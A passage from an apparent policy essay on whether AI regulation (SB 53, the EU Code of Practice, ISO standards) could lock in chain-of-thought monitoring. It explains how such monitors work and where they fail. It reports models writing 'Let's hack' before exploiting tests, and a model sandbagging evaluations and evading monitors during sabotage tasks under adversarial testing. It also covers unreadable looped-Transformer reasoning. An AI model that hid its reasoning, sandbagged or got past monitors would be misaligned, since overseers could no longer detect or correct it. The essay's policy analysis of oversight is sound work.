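| SB 53 | Process and disclosure | Developer chooses its methods | Framework every year, legal definitions every year from 2027 |
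| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Company can leave out a listed control if it justifies this | ISO reviews its standards about every five years |
| European drafts for high-risk systems | Process for quality management, otherwise unsettled | Company can prove compliance without the standard | Commission can withdraw a citation after an objection |

The European Commission's text of the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which works against lock-in because a method that was good enough last year may not be good enough next year. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the Code as an incentive for measurably safer practices. But if all providers use the same method, officials may have little to compare it with when they decide what the state of the art is.

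Signatories to the Code commit to evaluations "such as" benchmarks, red teaming (in which testers attack the model) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. These are examples, so other techniques are allowed. But the recital on alternative methods expects a provider to demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" (European Commission, 2025), so a provider that tries something new has the burden of proof.

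The Code's duties are lighter for "similarly safe or safer" models, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, this includes the duty to publish summaries. This lighter treatment could favour familiar designs as well as incumbents. Similarity is easiest to show for a model built in the same way as one that already complies. A new design might be safer but still have to go through the full process because there is no comparable model to measure it against.

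SB 53 carries much less risk of locking in one oversight method, because it relies on disclosure. Brookings reports that large developers must review and update their frameworks every year. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the state's annual review concerns the law's scope, so it would update who counts as a frontier developer but not necessarily what developers must describe.

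A single approach could still spread through the law's clause on industry-consensus best practices, which also covers national and international standards (Governor of California, 2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already lists ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework as informing its approach. Roberts and Ziosi found that companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001, although few had adopted most other international AI standards. Labs may therefore converge on the same management process, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how to detect whether a model is deceiving its overseers.

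Most of the European drafts are still confidential, so outsiders can't check them for named techniques. The Commission requires tests to be reproducible, which will push the drafters towards detailed test procedures. These let two laboratories get the same result, but they go out of date fastest.

### Reading a model's reasoning

None of these texts makes reading a model's written reasoning the only required oversight method. But a future standard seems most likely to favour this method, since OpenAI proposed in November that developers prove they can monitor a model before it passes the first capability limit.

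A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before it answers. A second AI system reads these steps along with other information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or have someone look more closely. Models have sometimes written things as plain as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

The method works partly because most current models are Transformers, which produce each piece of text by passing information up through a stack of layers. Information can return to the lower layers only as text that the model has written and then reads again. So if a task takes a long enough series of steps, the model has to write some of them down. On easier tasks it may still tend to write out its reasoning, but it doesn't have to, so a monitor can't rely on it.

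Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this an opportunity that might not last. The contributors included Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and people from government and independent organisations. They recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. Under these recommendations, a developer could still choose a design without readable reasoning, but should document the decision.

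Korbak and colleagues did not recommend a legal requirement, and some of their points count against a rigid one. They wanted developers to publish test results only for as long as the tests had safety value, and to use chain-of-thought monitoring in addition to other methods. They also warned against a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its current form. Training a model directly on its reasoning can teach it to hide bad intentions, but it might also teach it to reason more safely. A rule banning such training would help keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, but it would also prevent that possible improvement.

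A year later OpenAI reported that the method was getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The model card, quoted by The Stack, calls the change a "substantial decrease".

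Most of these tests were adversarial, meaning OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less of its reasoning would also receive fewer flags.

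Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". One reason he gave is that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages in training. He added that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He still hoped to improve the method and combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

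So by 2026 the lab most associated with the method was looking for ways to supplement or replace it. A 2025 law requiring developers to read the chain of thought would already have started to become outdated.

### What would a monitorability rule exclude?

Astra's design adds another difficulty because it lets the model take more steps that no one can read. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that part of the model uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Pachocki replied to critics that OpenAI had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to the design.

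How a law would treat such models depends on how legislators define monitorability. Suppose testers plant 100 acts of sabotage in each of two models. By reading the written reasoning, they catch 90 in an ordinary model but only 40 in a looped one. They catch 92 in the looped model when they read its internal activity instead. If the law requires legible reasoning, only the ordinary model passes. If it requires a developer to catch at least 85 by any method, with a limit on false alarms, both pass.

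Nobody has yet shown that reading internal activity works that well, and the numbers are invented. But a legislator who wanted the second rule would also have trouble finding a measure for it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls efficient measurement an open problem and proposes two substitutes that are easier to measure, legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (roughly, whether the text includes the reasoning needed for the answer). A model that reasons without text would score badly on both, even if other methods could monitor it well. A regulator that adopted these scores because they were available would unintentionally write one technique into the standard.

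Safety cases could also lock in one method, even though developers write their own arguments. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what an argument based on a model's written reasoning would need. Advanced models would have to keep producing readable reasoning, or developers would have to train another model to translate it into text. Developers would also need to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. If a regulator accepted a few safety cases like this and came to expect them, developers would in practice have to provide readable reasoning even if no law required it.

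A monitorability standard would affect some rival methods more than others. Interpretability research could satisfy a broadly worded rule because it tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, although Korbak and colleagues thought it needed further breakthroughs before labs could rely on it. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 when all three worked at OpenAI, is less likely to count. Two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. This tests whether an answer withstands opposing arguments but doesn't show how the model reached it, so a lab that was very good at using debate could still fail a monitorability test.

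The rule would give labs less reason to fund research on debate, though it wouldn't ban it. A lab with twenty oversight researchers and a monitorability test to pass will probably assign most of them to monitoring.

### When exclusion is the purpose

Many safety researchers would reply that a rule against unreadable reasoning is supposed to keep out designs that nobody can oversee. A looped model may be cheaper and more capable, but that doesn't make it easier to oversee.

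Recent events support this argument. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct July's attack on Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports about Astra's design were true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other labs copying the technique and taking it further.

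Competition makes it hard for a lab to hold back alone. If loops halve the cost of running a model, a lab that refuses to use them has to charge more or earn less. Unreadable reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a lab's output, which gives labs a second commercial reason to adopt it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for this reason. He said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

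Lock-in could also happen without a rule. If the industry builds its chips, software and research around unreadable designs, returning to readable ones will become expensive, and labs may be stuck with models they can't monitor. Prohibiting unreadable designs for a few years would keep both options open. This is a good argument for a temporary rule, because it applies only until overseers have another way to see what such models are doing.

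The argument is weaker if written reasoning becomes uninformative anyway, as Pachocki expects it might. A ban on loops would then deny everyone a large saving, which matters most to entrants with little computing power, even as the permitted models' written reasoning became less informative to overseers. Korbak and colleagues warned that monitoring can create a false sense of safety when a model doesn't need to think out loud. A rule that requires proof of detection is better than a ban on the design because it would exclude unreadable models only until somebody could monitor them.

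### The labs' own assurances

Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't want the law to pick a technique. In December 2025 Anthropic said its plan for a federal transparency law avoids any attempt to "lock in specific technical approaches that may not make sense over time". The plan mostly fits that description, since it would require a published safety framework and a system card for each model but wouldn't prescribe a particular test or threshold.

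But those are the documents Anthropic already published, and the plan shows how a process rule can go out of date. It listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, along with models acting on their own against their developers' wishes. It didn't list cyberattacks, although Anthropic's compliance framework covered them. Six months later Amodei was calling for compulsory testing, largely because of what Mythos Preview could do to computer security. The list began with "including", so a court could have read it as open-ended. A less careful draft might have left developers free to ignore cyberattacks, even though they turned out to be the first danger to matter.

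OpenAI's November proposal is harder to reconcile with the company's promise to accommodate different technical approaches, because it favours perplexity as a measure. However, its monitorability test for the first threshold requires a result that a lab could in principle achieve without written reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

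Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A standard that kept that wording would work against lock-in by rewarding developers for replacing the current method. But if negotiators can't agree on what counts as a successor, they may settle for a score on existing tests.

Perplexity is more likely to cause problems. OpenAI concedes that no model can predict text perfectly and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will accompany larger gains in ability. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow increasingly large jumps in capability between safety checks. Negotiators would need to revise the intervals regularly, or switch to another measure when perplexity stopped being useful.

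### Which safeguards would work?

The most obvious way to avoid locking in one technique is to require results rather than methods, but someone has to keep the measure of those results up to date. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that rewording a test's questions can change a model's score substantially. Tests also leak into training data, so a model may do well because it has seen the answers. Publishing a test lets others reproduce the results but makes a leak more likely. A regulator could publish its method and some sample questions, and keep replacing the secret questions it uses for the real test.

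Equivalence clauses, which allow any method that works as well as the named one, are easy to write and have worked elsewhere. OSHA generally doesn't penalise an employer who follows a newer private standard instead of the agency's old rule, as long as workers are at least as well protected. The 1969 text on flammable liquids is therefore much less harmful than it looks.

Equivalence to the accepted method is harder to show for AI oversight. An inspector can compare two ways of storing petrol fairly easily, but there is no settled way to compare reading a model's reasoning with reading its internal activity. An entrant with a new method would have to pay for the comparison, while a lab using the accepted method would not. Regulators could reduce this burden by publishing each decision and letting every developer rely on it. Publication would also prevent the kind of private interpretation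 that ruined Hydrolevel.

Expiry dates force a decision that officials might otherwise put off. If a whole law expires, though, the public may lose its protection because a legislature is deadlocked, and every renewal gives the labs' lobbyists another chance to weaken the law. It would be safer to make the duty to oversee a model permanent and let official approval of any particular method lapse after, say, two years unless new tests show that it still works. On that schedule, a regulator that approved chain-of-thought monitoring in mid-2025 would have had to review it by mid-2027, with the Astra results available. An expiry date would also help with Farrell and Saloner's problem, because developers who were waiting for each other would know when the others had to reconsider.

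Roberts and Ziosi recommend that newer institutions write the detailed specifications. This would also make updates easier, because those institutions could replace an outdated test without a committee having to revise its standard. But it would protect entrants only if the newer institutions were independent of the labs, which a forum of incumbents would not be.

All these safeguards depend on people outside the labs being able to test the methods. Paskov and colleagues propose an EU taskforce of vetted, independent researchers to maintain and update evaluation standards, because they fear that rigid standards would hold back a young field. The taskforce could sit within one of the expert bodies the AI Act created. They also want evaluation software that works with any model design, which would let outsiders check a lab's claims and ease the burden of compliance costs on small developers.

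A public testing body would have to test oversight methods as well as models. It could plant the same misbehaviour in several models, including one whose reasoning is unreadable, and invite developers and academics to try to catch it. Open-weight models would be good enough for much of this work. But the most important results concern the strongest models, and testers would need access to those models' full written reasoning and internal activity, which labs usually keep private. A law that lets developers choose between methods should therefore also give public testers that access. Otherwise, officials would have to rely on a lab's own claim that its method was the best available.
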